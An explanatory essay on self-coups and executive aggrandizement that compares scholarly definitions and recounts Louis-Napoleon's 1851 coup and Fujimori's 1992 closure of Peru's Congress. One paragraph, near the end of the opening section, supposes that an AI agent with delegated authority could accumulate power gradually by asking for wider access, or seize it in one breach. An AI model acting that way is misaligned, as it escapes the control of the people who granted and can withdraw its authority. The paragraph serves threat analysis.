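# Self-coups and executive aggrandizement, and whether an AI with delegated authority would follow the same route

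## What is a self-coup, and how does it differ from executive aggrandizement?

A self-coup, often called by the Spanish word *autogolpe*, is a seizure of power by a leader who already holds executive office lawfully. Usually a president closes the legislature, suspends the constitution and rules by decree, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992, the example most writers on the subject cite. Executive aggrandizement is a slower way to a similar end. An elected leader weakens the checks on the office one after another, mostly through laws, referendums and appointments that are formally valid. These checks are the bodies that can stop or remove an executive, such as legislatures, courts, election commissions and a free press.

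In both self-coups and executive aggrandizement, the attacker is the incumbent, the person or party that already legitimately holds power. Political scientists usually discuss both as democratic backsliding, the state-led weakening or elimination of the institutions that sustain a democracy, although some exclude self-coups.

### Coup, self-coup and aggrandizement

The ordinary coup d'état has the most settled definition. After comparing 14 earlier studies, Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, defined it as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other elites inside the state to unseat the sitting chief executive. The attempt counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. This definition excludes popular uprisings, foreign invasions, and plots that never got past talk. It also excludes self-coups, since a leader cannot unseat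 himself, and Powell and Thyne removed 52 of them from their list.

The self-coup is closer to the original meaning of "coup" than the military coup is. When the French scholar Gabriel Naudé wrote about coups in 1639, he meant the "bold and extraordinary acts" of princes, who broke the common law and pleaded the general good. *A Coup At the Capitol?* (Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues, 2022) reports that people of the time applied the word to Louis XIII's 1628 campaign against the Huguenots at La Rochelle, and that it came to cover moves against rulers as well as by them only after the French Revolution. *Coup with Adjectives* (Marsteintredet and Malamud, 2019) connects the change to popular sovereignty, which separated the ruler from the state. A ruler who breaks the constitution is then attacking something that does not belong to him. The prefix "self-" became necessary only once "coup"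 had come to suggest an attack on the ruler.

*On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) introduced the term "executive aggrandizement". In a self-coup, which Bermeo also calls an executive coup, a freely elected chief executive suspends the constitution outright to amass power in a single sweep. In aggrandizement, the executive weakens the checks on their power more slowly, one by one. Its defining feature is that the changes have a legal basis. Either a vote approves them or an official who won a free election lawfully decrees them, so the executive can present them as the people's will. Between 2006 and 2008, for example, President Abdoulaye Wade of Senegal curtailed the right to protest, tampered with the electoral calendar, changed legislative rules to hamper a possible rival, and created an upper house dominated by his own appointees.

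Self-coups and executive aggrandizement can be hard to tell apart. In 2007, Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, asked voters to approve elections for a constitutional assembly, and 82 percent did. At his urging, the new assembly sent the sitting Congress into permanent recess and took over its legislative work. Fujimori dissolved Peru's Congress himself. Bermeo classes the Peruvian case as an executive coup and the Ecuadorian one as aggrandizement, and the difference is almost entirely that Ecuadorians voted first.

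| | Coup d'état | Self-coup | Executive aggrandizement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Soldiers or other state insiders, against the executive | The incumbent | An elected incumbent, usually with a legislative majority |
| By what means | Force, the threat of it, or another illegal move | Suspending the constitution, closing the legislature, ruling by decree | Laws, referendums, constitutional amendments, appointments |
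| How fast | Hours or days | One sweep | Years |
| How legal it looks | Illegal, though the makers often promise elections | Illegal, though the incumbent usually cites a legal ground | Mostly legal, step by step |
| Does one event mark it? | Yes | Yes | No |

### Bermeo's six forms

Bermeo sorts backsliding into six forms and argues that three have become less common since the Cold War: the open-ended coup, whose leaders do not promise to give up power; the executive coup; and blatant election-day fraud. The other three have persisted or become more common. They are the promissory coup, in which the plotters claim to be defending democracy by removing an elected government and promise to hold elections; executive aggrandizement; and strategic manipulation of elections, which happens long before polling day, for instance when a government keeps rivals off the ballot or packs the electoral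 commission.

Her evidence that executive coups have declined is stronger than her evidence that executive aggrandizement has grown. She lists five executive coups in the 1990s (Peru, Armenia, Belarus, Zambia and Haiti) and finds that Niger was the only democracy to suffer one between 2000 and 2013. With numbers that small, a few events can change the trend, and her data end before the attempts in Peru in 2022 and South Korea in 2024. She also finds that promissory coups rose from 35 percent of successful coups before 1990 to 85 percent afterwards, but she gives no such count for executive aggrandizement. Instead, she describes Turkey and Ecuador at length and Senegal and Ukraine briefly, and names Sri Lanka and Mozambique as further examples. These cases show that leaders of very different politics use the method, but they are weaker evidence that leaders use it more often than they used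 to.

Bermeo does explain why executive aggrandizement would spread. Foreign donors began to cut aid after illegal removals of elected governments, and she cites strong evidence that these sanctions reduced the number of coups. Election monitors made ballot-stuffing riskier. Neither pressure does much to stop a law passed by an elected parliament, and so, as Bermeo argues, the newer forms of backsliding draw their legitimacy from the institutions that promoters of democracy had prioritized.

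### The dispute over definitions

Bermeo counts the self-coup as one kind of backsliding, but Haggard and Kaufman exclude it in *Backsliding*. They define backsliding as the incremental erosion of democratic institutions, rules and norms by duly elected governments. They want to study threats that arise from the constitutional process itself, and an abrupt civilian seizure of power breaks with that process. They accept that self-coups remain an important, if diminishing, danger. The exclusion suits their theory, in which gradual change helps cause backsliding because each breach makes the next one easier. It also lets them distinguish "erosion", in which the country stays a democracy with weaker institutions, from "reversion", in which it ends up under authoritarian rule.

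By contrast, Baturo and Tolstrup (2023), in *Incumbent takeovers*, use a single broad category. They define a takeover as an event in which a ruling executive significantly reduces the formal or informal constraints on his or her own power, whether or not the country is a democracy. Viktor Orbán's Hungary and Xi Jinping's China both count. They define it this broadly for practical reasons: leaders in both kinds of regime close parliaments and evade term limits, and a long takeover can turn one kind of regime into the other, as Hugo Chávez's did in Venezuela. The drawback is that the same term covers both closing a parliament and a gradual erosion of constraints, though Baturo and Tolstrup do estimate how long each spell of takeover lasted.

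Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Essex, draws a third distinction, using "autocoup" only for cases in which an incumbent extends his time in office beyond the original limit by extra-constitutional means. Gaining more power without more time in office is aggrandizement. Zhu gives three arguments for this definition. First, a coup cuts a leader's tenure short, whatever happens to the powers of the office, so its opposite should be extending tenure. Second, leaders mostly gather power in order to stay, since otherwise they would be strengthening a successor whose interests may differ from theirs. Third, researchers can check when a term ends, while "broader executive power" is a matter of judgement.

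The argument from measurement is good, but the argument about motive is weaker, because a president may well want to rule without a hostile congress, or to be safe from prosecution, during his current term. Zhu's rule also produces some strange results. Zhu does not count Fujimori's closure of Congress as an autocoup until the 1993 constitution allowed him to run again, but includes Carlos Menem for amending Argentina's constitution so that he could seek re-election. Zhu includes such legal methods on the ground that they defeat the purpose of a term limit even when they respect its letter, but deciding which methods do so still depends a good deal on the researcher's judgement. Bermeo, by contrast, treats a similar step, the Ecuadorian legislature's 2015 vote to abolish presidential term limits, as part of aggrandizement.

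Goldsmith's definition in *Power Grabs from the Top* (2024) is the closest to common usage. He looks for a sudden, illegal act in which the leader takes a direct part, while granting that self-coups overlap with slower, quasi-legal takeovers. Totals vary widely with the definition. Zhu counts 83 autocoups since 1945, Goldsmith counts 147 self-coups since 1950, and Baturo and Tolstrup count 495 takeovers since 1918. A success rate from one list is therefore a poor guide to the events on another. Comparing sudden and gradual routes to power requires something like Goldsmith's criteria for the sudden route and Bermeo's for the gradual one, because the other schemes either merge the two or omit one.

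### What office gives an incumbent

In Edward Luttwak's definition of a coup, which Marsteintredet and Malamud quote, plotters infiltrate a small but critical part of the state and use it to take control of the rest from the government. An incumbent can skip the infiltration because police chiefs, prosecutors and treasury officials routinely take the government's instructions. They can help carry out a conspiracy without joining it. This works only as long as officials obey. Senegal's prime minister Mamadou Dia failed to take power in 1962 because he could not win support throughout the army. (Powell and Thyne code the episode as an ordinary coup attempt.)

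Office also gives a leader lawful powers to stretch, such as issuing decrees and appointing judges, which a military plotter lacks. Haggard and Kaufman remark that executives can do much damage on their own because they hold such diverse powers, though changing laws and institutions also takes a compliant legislature. Khaled el-Azm stretched his powers far in Syria in 1962. He became premier through a vote of confidence, then quickly dissolved parliament and began to rule by decree. Powell and Thyne judged these moves constitutional. They left out his bid for extraconstitutional control because the leader himself had made it.

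People also presume that a government's acts are legal until somebody shows otherwise, and Bermeo explains why that is hard to do. Established democracies change their laws on elections, media and associations all the time, so a change alone doesn't show its purpose. Foreign critics of a law passed by an elected parliament appear to be insulting the country's sovereignty. The institutions under attack may have poor records, and people who defend a court that has shielded corrupt politicians lose credibility.

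Incumbents nearly always claim this presumption, even on the sudden route, so whether to call an event a coup is itself disputed. As Marsteintredet and Malamud point out, the United States must suspend aid to a country that has had a coup, the European Union has similar clauses, and the Organization of American States may suspend a member. A president in trouble therefore gains by calling his opponents coup-mongers, and they gain by denying it. Marsteintredet and Malamud also think that observers have widened the concept as real coups have become rarer, which led to terms such as "soft", "judicial" and "parliamentary" coup and to the dispute over whether Brazil's Congress impeached Dilma Rousseff in 2016 or overthrew her.

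Scholars disagree about what counts as a coup. In the forum that Powell and colleagues edited, Amy Erica Smith and Lucas Borba call "coup" an essentially contested concept, meaning that people disagree about how to use it partly because they disagree about values. They propose sorting events by whether the act removes a leader or keeps one in power, and by whether its means are ostensibly constitutional. The word "ostensibly" lets a researcher record an incumbent's legal claim without ruling on it. Mwita Chacha, in the same forum, finds that the African Union has made some headway in stigmatizing coups against incumbents but has paid little attention to leaders who keep power unconstitutionally. The storming of the United States Capitol on January 6, 2021 set off the same argument. Monty Marshall and Donna Ramsey Marshall, who maintain a coup dataset, said that Donald Trump's conduct after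 the 2020 election qualified as an "auto-coup", a category that they do not count among coups.

The question also arises for AI systems because they too can now start from a position inside an institution. Companies and public bodies give AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, a role, a budget and permissions, such as reading a firm's mail, changing its code or paying suppliers up to a limit. These agents hold delegated authority, the power to decide or act that a person or organisation assigns to a human or AI agent. Ambassadors and purchasing managers hold it too. An AI system pursuing goals its developers and users did not intend would not need to break in as a hacker does. Staff and other software would already be acting on its instructions, and a request for slightly wider access would look like ordinary administration. The system might gain power gradually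 through such requests or in one open breach, as a president might through executive aggrandizement or a self-coup. Unlike a president, though, it is not elected, and whoever assigned its authority can in principle withdraw it without a vote.

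## How did Louis-Napoleon turn a presidency into an empire?

Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, a nephew of Napoleon I, won the French presidency in December 1848, used troops to close parliament in December 1851 and became emperor in December 1852. The 1851 coup fits even Zhu's narrow definition of an autocoup, because it kept him in office past the end of his term. In the two years before the coup, he had used the ordinary powers of a president, mainly the power to hire and dismiss.

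### The constitution of 1848

France became a republic again in February 1848, after a revolution against King Louis-Philippe. Anceau's *Le coup d'État du 2 décembre 1851* (2009) traces the constitution of 4 November to its drafters' fears of an all-powerful single chamber, like the Convention of 1792, and of a president who would make himself dictator.

The constitution of 1848 gave the power to make laws to a single Assembly, elected by all adult men every three years, and executive power to a president, elected by the same voters for four. The president could choose and dismiss ministers freely, but a minister had to countersign everything else he did. He could not serve two terms in a row or dissolve the Assembly. Under Article 68, any attempt by him to stop it from meeting was high treason, for which a High Court would try him. The Assembly could remove him only for high treason, so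 neither had much power over the other.

Amending the constitution was very difficult. The Assembly could start the process only in the last year of its term, and had to vote for the change three times, a month apart, each time by three quarters of the votes cast. It then had to dissolve itself and let voters elect a special assembly to write the amendment.

Some of the constitution's drafters had wanted no president, or one not directly elected by the people. They had Louis-Napoleon in mind, who had already tried twice to overthrow Louis-Philippe. Most deputies kept the popular vote because they expected that no candidate would win both an absolute majority and two million votes, in which case the constitution let them choose the president. On 10 and 11 December 1848, Louis-Napoleon won 5.4 million votes, or 74 percent.

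### Lawful steps, 1849 to 1851

The new president had no party in the Assembly, and his first ministers were conservatives who dismissed his projects as ravings. General Nicolas Changarnier, who commanded both the national guard and the army division in Paris, joined some conservative politicians in offering three times to restore the empire for him by force, but Louis-Napoleon refused each time. On 30 October 1849 he replaced the cabinet with less prominent men. The Assembly, which by then had a monarchist majority, grumbled but accepted the change because he had the right to make it.

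In the spring of 1850, by-election gains by the far left alarmed both the president and the majority. The Spectator reported that May on a bill from his interior minister, Baroche, that would require men to have lived in one place for three years to vote, instead of six months. The law of 31 May fell hardest on workers who moved to find jobs, and according to Kartable, a French school-revision site, the electorate dropped from 9 million to under 7 million. Deputies voted for the law, so they took most of the blame. Alexis de Tocqueville, who wrote *Democracy in America* and was himself a deputy, resented this. He complained in an unsigned letter to *The Times* of London, reprinted in New Zealand in 1852 and held by the newspaper archive Papers Past, that the president had first proposed the law and then courted popularity by attacking it.

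The quarrel over the army was more dangerous. At a review at Satory on 10 October 1850, cavalrymen shouted "Vive l'Empereur!" as they rode past the president. Changarnier, by now on bad terms with him, issued an order reminding soldiers not to express political opinions under arms. He offered his services to the Assembly's majority and suggested locking the president up in the fortress of Vincennes. On 3 January 1851 he promised the majority his support in a speech to the Assembly, and the president decided to dismiss him. No minister would countersign the dismissal, so the president appointed new ministers from outside the Assembly who would.

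The Assembly responded on 18 January with a vote of no confidence in the ministers, which passed by 415 to 286, but it did not defend Changarnier. Marx, in *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte*, a pamphlet he wrote in the months after the coup, pointed out that the motion could not mention the general. The monarchists needed republican votes, and Changarnier's dismissal was the one thing the ministers had done that republicans liked. The president changed his cabinet again, and Changarnier stayed dismissed. For Marx, the vote proved that the Party of Order, as the monarchist majority called itself, had lost the ministry, the army and finally its own majority.

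By this time French politicians were thinking about the spring of 1852, when the country would elect a new Assembly and a new president. Conservatives expected a victory for the "reds". No candidate came near Louis-Napoleon in popularity, but the constitution barred him from standing again. Prefects, the officials who ran the departments for the central government, had already encouraged local councils to ask for a change in the constitution. Now all but seven of the departmental councils asked for one, and petitions gathered almost 1.5 million signatures. Tocqueville presented the committee's report in favour. On 19 July 1851, 446 deputies voted for revision and 278 against, which left it 97 votes short of the required three quarters.

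Until then, according to Anceau, no source shows that the president was planning a coup, though his half-brother Charles de Morny and his old companion Persigny had been urging one for months. In early August, for the first time, he did not reject the idea. On 20 August the plotters settled on it at Saint-Cloud. Only about ten men knew, including General Saint-Arnaud, to whom the president had given a division in Paris, and General Magnan, the new commander of the army there. They first meant to strike while the Assembly was on holiday, but gave up the plan two weeks before the date because Saint-Arnaud had made demands, the police prefect Carlier had talked too much, and deputies on holiday could have organised resistance in the provinces.

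The president used the delay to try one more lawful, or at least less unlawful, route. On 8 October he proposed repealing the electoral law of 1850. With the poor back on the rolls, he could hope to win so many votes in 1852 that the Assembly would have to accept him despite the ban. The Assembly narrowly refused, though the left voted with him. During the crisis he had also formed a new cabinet, with Saint-Arnaud as minister of war, and replaced Carlier, who was wavering, with Maupas, a provincial prefect whom Anceau calls unscrupulous. The president could lawfully make each of these appointments, and together they gave the plotters control of the war ministry, the Paris garrison and the Paris police.

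### Why the Assembly did not take command of troops

In November the questors, the deputies who ran the Assembly's administration, tried to protect the Assembly by proposing that its president be able to call on troops and officials without going through the minister of war. Tocqueville maintained that the Assembly already had this right under the constitution, and that deputies rejected the proposal because they feared a clash with the executive.

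Anceau attributes the defeat to the left, which deserted the questors. Republicans saw the monarchist majority that had taken the vote from the poor asking for its own soldiers. Michel de Bourges told the deputies that an "invisible sentinel", the people, was guarding them. Jules Favre said that if the majority really believed the president was conspiring, it should accuse him, and if it was only pretending, it was conspiring itself. Some on the right were preparing to arrest the president, as several well-informed people wrote at the time.

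The measure probably would not have saved the Assembly. The plotters had decided to act at once if it passed, and Saint-Arnaud and Magnan already held their commands. Afterwards, the president's side used the proposal as its excuse. A supporter of the coup claimed in a history that Louis-Napoleon made up his mind only after this "act of hostility", but the meeting at Saint-Cloud had taken place almost three months earlier.

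### 2 December 1851

The plotters code-named the operation "Rubicon" and set it first for 20 November, then the 25th, and finally 2 December, the anniversary of Napoleon's coronation and of his victory at Austerlitz. Saint-Arnaud sent the troops circulars on the duty of passive obedience, and Magnan told his twenty generals to be ready. Few people outside the plot expected a coup so soon. Victor Hugo, then a deputy, recalled in a memoir on Project Gutenberg that his colleague Charras had unloaded his pistols on 1 December because it had become embarrassing to believe a coup was coming.

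That evening the president gave his usual Monday ball at the Élysée palace, and at about ten he held a last meeting there with the plotters. Morny then took over the interior ministry, while Maupas called in the 48 police commissioners of Paris one by one, told them of a plot against the state, and ordered them to arrest leading opponents. One refused, and Maupas had him locked up. Two hours later the army occupied the key points of the city. The police arrested 78 people, most of them in their beds. They included 16 deputies, among them the former prime minister Adolphe Thiers, and the generals who might have led a defence, such as Changarnier. The director of the national printing office was in on the plot but his workers were not, so the workers set the proclamations in fragments.

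By half past six, posters announced that the president had dissolved the Assembly and the Council of State, restored universal male suffrage, called a vote by the people, and declared a state of siege. In his appeal to the people, which 1851.fr (2017) reproduces, he accused the Assembly of forging weapons for civil war and of attacking a power that he held "directly from the people". He claimed to be saving the Republic from the royalists. Even Hugo admitted that many Parisians took the news with indifference or satisfaction, because they disliked the Assembly. The streets were calm when the president rode out at ten.

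The deputies who were still free tried to enforce the constitution. Soldiers with bayonets drove one group from the doors of the Assembly, and some sixty deputies who got inside had to leave when its president, Dupin, gave way. About 300 then met in a nearby town hall. Tocqueville estimated that four fifths of them were conservatives. Citing Article 68, they declared Louis-Napoleon deposed, took over the executive power, summoned the High Court and put General Oudinot in command of the army. They read the decrees to the soldiers at the door, whose officers hesitated and left to get new orders. The troops returned with two police commissioners. When the deputies refused to disperse, the commissioners took the two presiding members by the collar, and the others followed arm in arm. About 220 deputies in all walked through the streets to a barracks, and police vans later took them to prison.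 The government released most of them two days later.

The High Court also tried to stop Louis-Napoleon. Its judges met without waiting for the deputies' summons, opened a case of high treason and named a prosecutor, but a police commissioner ordered them to leave. They sat once more, on 3 December, and then adjourned indefinitely. Tocqueville was proud that the judges had followed the law when the army would not. But no military commander acted on the court's proceedings or the Assembly's decree, although Article 68 was very clear.

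On 3 December, republican deputies, Hugo among them, called the people of Paris to arms. Many workers held back, since the army had crushed their rising in June 1848, but some built barricades, and soldiers killed a deputy named Baudin on one of them. For a day or so the outcome looked uncertain. The president could not form a government, and notables whose names he had printed on a list of advisers protested that they had never agreed to be on it. Maupas wanted to fill the streets with troops at once, but Morny prevailed with his plan to let the revolt grow and then crush it. On the afternoon of 4 December the army took every barricade. On the boulevards it also fired into a crowd and killed about a hundred people, many of them passers-by. Estimates of the dead and wounded in the Paris fighting run from under 400, according to the French authorities, to over 2,000, according to the British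 ambassador.

The provinces put up more resistance than Paris. Perhaps 100,000 people rose in 27 departments, mostly in the centre and south. Most were peasants, led by lawyers, doctors and shopkeepers. Few were fighting for the conservative Assembly; many had expected 1852 to bring a democratic and social republic. Rebels held Digne, the capital of the Basses-Alpes, for several days, but the risings were unconnected, and the army put down the last of them in the third week of December.

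These revolts helped the president. On 8 December he proclaimed himself the saviour of society, and frightened conservatives who had held back now supported him, including many of the deputies he had arrested. Former deputies took seven of the nine posts in his new government. The authorities punished more than 26,000 people, some in places where almost nothing had happened. From February 1852, panels of a prefect, a general and a magistrate met in private and sentenced thousands to exile, deportation or police supervision without hearing the accused or witnesses. The president pardoned many of them.

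### The plebiscite and the empire

On 20 and 21 December 1851, voters decided whether to keep Louis-Napoleon in power and let him write a constitution. Officially, 7,439,216 voted yes and 640,737 no, while about 1.4 million stayed away. A third of the country was under a state of siege, only friendly newspapers could appear, and opponents were in hiding, in prison or abroad. Soldiers and sailors had to vote in open registers, though civilians could vote in secret. Tocqueville, writing before the vote, called the appeal to the people an "odious mockery" because the government was asking for an opinion on facts it had suppressed.

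Anceau nevertheless thinks that most French people were content with the coup, and cites opponents who admitted as much. A free vote might well have gone the same way, by a smaller margin. But voters could not bring the Assembly back, and nobody knew what would follow a no, so a yes was partly a vote against chaos. Louis-Napoleon said on 31 December that more than seven million votes had just absolved him.

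The constitution of 14 January 1852 gave Louis-Napoleon ten years in office and no limit on terms. It also gave him the sole right to propose laws, as *Les élections législatives sous le Second Empire* (2022) describes. He appointed the members of a new Senate for life. Voters still elected the lower house, but its term rose from three years to six, and its membership fell from the old Assembly's 705 to 261. When a second plebiscite approved the empire in November 1852, little remained to change except his title and the rule of succession. He became Napoleon III on 2 December 1852, a year to the day after the coup.

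### Marx and Tocqueville

Tocqueville, whom the police arrested with the other deputies, and Marx, who followed events from London, both condemned the coup and thought the Assembly had been feeble. Tocqueville blamed its feebleness on parties that could not agree and a majority so anxious to avoid a quarrel that its moderation became "pusillanimity", but he held Louis-Napoleon responsible for the crime itself. Marx blamed class interests. The Party of Order joined propertied monarchists who backed two rival dynasties, and he thought they feared the workers more than the president, so they kept giving up the means of resisting him. He thought the president's own support came from peasants with small plots, the largest class in France, who lived too far apart to organise and looked to a strong ruler to act for them.

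Marx also argued that the 1848 constitution invited violence, because the Assembly could remove the president lawfully but he could remove the Assembly only by breaking the constitution. This overstates the difference, since the Assembly could act only once he had committed treason. Tocqueville, who had helped write the constitution, also came to see it as the source of the trouble.

Tocqueville's letter is better evidence than Marx's account for 2 December itself, but weaker for the months before. He wanted to persuade English readers that the Assembly had not plotted against the president, so he reported that it had voted for revising the constitution by an "immense majority". He left out that the motion had failed, which was the main reason for the coup. Marx's theory explains the plebiscite better than Tocqueville's talk of terror and deception, since a majority voted no in only one rural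 canton in France. But peasants also led the largest resistance to the coup, and Marx could explain this only by saying that Louis-Napoleon represented the conservative peasant and not the revolutionary one.

The approaching end of Louis-Napoleon's term explains the timing of his coup. Class interest and ambition do not, since he was as ambitious in 1849, when Changarnier offered him the empire, and the peasants were as fond of him. But he then had three years left in office. By December 1851 he had five months, and the Assembly had refused to revise the constitution or widen the electorate. An incumbent usually has more to lose by waiting as the end of a term approaches, and waiting would have left Louis-Napoleon either out of office or an illegal candidate.

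## How did Fujimori close Congress in 1992 and stay in power?

Alberto Fujimori closed Peru's Congress on 5 April 1992, during a fight with it over who made the laws. He had more than three years of his term left, so a deadline like Louis-Napoleon's does not explain his decision. As in France, the president had already used lawful powers to ensure that a reliable general led the army, and he held a vote after closing Congress. He stayed in office for eight more years, mostly by gradual methods.

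### A president without a majority

Fujimori, an engineer and a political unknown, beat the novelist Mario Vargas Llosa in a run-off for the presidency in 1990, but his party had only a minority in Congress. Cameron (1998), in *Presidential Coups d'État and Regime Change*, attributes this to the run-off system, in which a candidate who comes second in the first round can win the presidency without much support in the legislature. Prices were rising by more than 7,000 percent a year, as McMillan and Zoido (2004) report in *How to Subvert Democracy*, and the state was fighting the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement, in a war that eventually killed 69,000 people.

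Fujimori's free-market reforms sharply reduced inflation but caused a deep recession. According to *Return of the caudillo* (Mauceri, 1997), he spent his first two years building support among businessmen, foreign lenders and the military command. His link to the generals was Vladimiro Montesinos, a lawyer from his 1990 campaign who became his adviser and ran the national intelligence service. The army had discharged Montesinos in the 1970s on charges of selling secret documents to the United States, and he had since worked for Colombian drug dealers.

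### The power to legislate by decree

Congress gave Fujimori less trouble in these years than he later claimed. Mauceri finds that it passed almost all of his programme and delegated some of its lawmaking power to him. Under the 1979 constitution, Congress could authorise the executive to issue legislative decrees, which had the force of law, on a specific subject and for a limited time.

Earlier congresses had been careless about these conditions. *El Poder Legislativo*, a chapter of the 2003 report by Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, describes how in December 1980 Congress let President Fernando Belaúnde repeal or amend any law made since the military took power in 1968. He issued more than 200 decrees within six months, and some changed laws that the military had nothing to do with. Two jurists, Marcial Rubio and Enrique Bernales, warned in 1981 that indiscriminate delegation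 could easily turn into a kind of constitutional "dictatorship".

In 1991 Congress again delegated legislative power to the cabinet. Law 25327 allowed it to legislate on national pacification, employment and private investment, according to a list in the archive of the Congreso de la República del Perú. Because the country was at war and in recession, these areas covered much of the government's work.

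In November 1991, Fujimori used legislative power that Congress had delegated to him to change the rules for the high command. Until then, the army's commander had served a single one-year term and had to come from the top 5 percent of his class at the army's graduate school. Legislative Decree No. 752 let the commanders of the services stay for as long as the president wished. Fujimori used it to keep General Nicolás Hermoza Ríos, an ally who had asked for the decree and would back him against Congress. Hermoza was still in command when Mauceri wrote in 1997.

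### Congress tries to take the power back

By late 1991 opposition in Congress was growing. Alan García, the previous president, was using his party, APRA, to rally opposition to the free-market reforms. Congress also began to undo decrees. *Ley N° 25400* (1992), for example, repealed Legislative Decree 763. Congress's most ambitious measure was Law 25397, which regulated the president's law-making powers in general. Delgado Guembes traces its history in *El debate parlamentario de la Ley N° 25397*.

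The law covered legislative decrees, emergency economic decrees, states of emergency and executive agreements with other countries. It required the government to report to Congress by fixed deadlines. It also limited emergency economic decrees to listed subjects, set a maximum period after which they lapsed, and let people challenge them in court. Fujimori sent the bill back with objections on 7 January 1992. The Senate voted 38 to 12 to override him, 102 deputies did the same six days later, and the president of Congress promulgated the law himself on 3 February. It took effect on 25 February, forty days before the self-coup.

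Some Peruvians argued that this law was itself a coup by the legislature against the executive, and that Fujimori's coup was a justified reply. The bill's history counts against this argument. Senator Bernales, who had warned about delegation in 1981, presented the first version on 8 August 1990, less than two weeks after Fujimori became president. The other three bills behind the law revived proposals from 1987 and 1989, under García. Cameron also found from the parliamentary debates that legislators wanted only to confirm Congress as the highest law-making authority and to make the executive justify its decrees. But the deputies left the Senate's version in committee for almost a year and took it up only in December 1991, after relations with Fujimori had soured, which probably made it look like an attack on him.

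Mauceri thinks the precise reasons for the self-coup remain unclear. He cites the growing opposition in Congress, Fujimori's contempt for the parties and the courts, and his allies' belief that they could carry out free-market reforms more effectively by authoritarian means.

### 5 April 1992 and the weeks after

On 5 April Fujimori suspended the constitution, closed both houses of Congress and declared emergency rule. He dismissed members of the Supreme Court and many other judges, and suspended Peru's new regional governments. The armed forces backed him and sent tanks through the streets. As Mauceri (1995) recounts in *State Reform, Coalitions, and The Neoliberal Autogolpe in Peru*, Fujimori said that democracy had to be "temporarily suspended" while he built new institutions, and blamed the insurgency, corruption in the parties and a Congress that obstructed his economic programme.

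Most polls showed that more than 70 percent of Peruvians approved of the self-coup. Many of them already thought Congress and the courts were corrupt. But Catherine Conaghan, a political scientist whom Mauceri cites, found that their support seemed to depend on Fujimori reforming these institutions and not setting up an outright dictatorship.

Fujimori at first proposed to rule by decree and hold plebiscites on what he had done. Foreign governments and lenders made him change this plan. The United States suspended aid, the International Monetary Fund suspended talks on Peru's debt, and several Latin American countries recalled their ambassadors. The Organization of American States called a meeting in the Bahamas that might have led to economic sanctions. Fujimori flew there, defended his actions and promised elections for an assembly that would write a new constitution. Peru regained an elected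 legislature, but it was a new one, and Fujimori was popular enough to expect to control it.

### A new constitution and a second term

On 13 November 1992, about two weeks before the assembly elections, the government discovered a plot by serving and retired officers to remove Fujimori and restore the 1979 constitution. The army did not split. The government watched officers closely and improved the high command's living standards, and the capture that year of the Shining Path's leader, Abimael Guzmán, eased much of the discontent.

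Fujimori's party won a majority of the 80 seats in the assembly. The assembly's constitution replaced two houses totaling 240 members with a single chamber of 120, and it allowed presidents to run for a second consecutive term. Fujimori no longer needed the legislature's approval to appoint ambassadors or senior officers, and he could issue urgent decrees without first asking Congress for the power. Between July 1995 and June 1996, according to Mauceri, Congress passed 99 laws while the executive issued 119 decrees with the force of law, 76 of them urgent decrees.

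Officials expected an easy victory in the referendum of October 1993, but only 52 percent of voters approved the constitution. The opposition parties had campaigned together against it, and the reforms had done little for the poor. The government then spent heavily on food, housing and public works, and Fujimori toured the country to take the credit. A new Ministry of the Presidency managed most of this spending and put up billboards at its building sites in orange, the colour of Fujimori's party. The economy grew by 12 percent in 1994, and in April 1995 he won re-election with 64 percent of the vote. After that, most leading opposition politicians conceded that they could not easily overturn the 1993 constitution and concentrated on smaller reforms.

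### The gradual methods that followed

With a loyal Congress, Fujimori no longer needed to suspend the constitution. In 1995 Congress granted an amnesty to members of the military involved in human rights abuses, after evidence emerged that a secret paramilitary group had killed students from La Cantuta university. In 1996 it reinterpreted the two-term limit so that he could run again in 2000, arguing that his first term did not count because it had begun under the old constitution. In 1997 it removed the Constitutional Tribunal judges who objected. The elected legislature voted for each of these steps, as is usual in executive aggrandizement, although Mauceri calls the removal of the judges unconstitutional.

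The government weakened local politicians in the same way. In Fujimori's first six years, it issued at least 49 laws and decrees that limited municipal powers. A 1996 decree gave the Ministry of the Presidency control of Glass of Milk, a programme for needy children that Lima's left-wing council had started and local politicians had used to organise opposition.

Baruch Ivcher, a naturalised citizen born in Israel, owned most of Channel 2, which in 1997 reported on torture inside the intelligence service and on Montesinos's unexplained income. The interior ministry withdrew his citizenship. Peruvian law did not allow foreigners to own a television channel, so a compliant judge gave control to minority shareholders who favoured the government. Ivcher later said that he had refused a bribe of 19 million dollars six months earlier. Silencing him this way led to protests in Lima and a critical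 resolution in the United States House of Representatives. When the Inter-American Court of Human Rights took up the case, Fujimori withdrew Peru from its jurisdiction.

### What Montesinos paid

Montesinos usually bribed people instead. He demanded signed receipts, wrote contracts, and filmed many of the payments so that he could expose anyone who betrayed him. After the government fell, McMillan and Zoido used receipts, transcripts of the recordings, testimony and reports from congressional inquiries to compile a list of what he paid. It covers only 1998 to 2000, when his main aim was to win Fujimori a third term.

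| Whom he paid | Usual payment per month | Estimated total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 |
| Legislators | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the larger ones | Over $3 million |

The total for judges is partly a guess because many of their payments are missing from the records, but the gap between television and the rest is too large for this to matter much. Channel 4, which had the most viewers, received 1.5 million dollars a month, about five times what all the opposition legislators received together. Under his contract with Channel 2, Montesinos could review each day's news before it aired, and the channel needed his written approval to broadcast anything about presidential or congressional candidates.

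McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check on the government. Their first reason is that TV channels had more bargaining power than legislators. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, so Montesinos needed ten more votes for a majority. He paid twelve opposition members to change parties, and none of them could hold out for much because he could turn to someone else. He paid a few more to stay in their parties and inform on their colleagues. But he needed every TV channel with a wide audience, since any one of them could do him serious harm.

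Their second reason is that judges and opposition politicians depend on publicity. They argue that control of the media was valuable to Montesinos on its own and more valuable with control of the courts, but that control of the courts was worth nothing to him without the media. A judge can rule against a president, but the president may ignore the ruling if the public never hears of it. Television also helps people coordinate resistance. Each person will resist only if they expect enough others to resist as well, and people who watch a scandal on a popular channel know that others have seen it too.

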